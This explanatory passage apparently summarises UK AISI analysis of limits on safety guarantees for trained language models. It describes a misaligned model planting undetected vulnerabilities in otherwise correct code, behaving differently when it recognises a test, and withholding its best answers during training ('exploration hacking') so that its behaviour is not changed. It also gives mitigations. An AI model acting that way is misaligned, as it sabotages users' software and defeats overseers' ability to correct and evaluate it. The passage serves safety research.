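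Harm can also come from answers that earn full reward. Many different programs may satisfy the same request, and UK AISI warns that a misaligned model could choose correct ones that create openings for later misuse. Suppose 1% of the correct programs contain a vulnerability that the reward does not detect. The exact KL-regularised optimum keeps that share at 1%, because the rewards are equal. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from it. At β = 0.1, raising the share to 10% lowers the objective by only 0.014, and a guarantee with ε = 0.1 would permit a share of about 36%.

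Testing for such failures has the same limit as measuring coverage. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and even that is not enough if the model can recognise a test. A model might also withhold its best answers during training to keep its behaviour from being changed, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI treats whether this happens in practice as an open question. It suggests using the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate what further exploration could achieve. This could reveal that the trained model is earning less reward than it could.

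For high-stakes uses, UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single output determines what happens. This would help with isolated failures, but not with a flaw that most of the outputs share.
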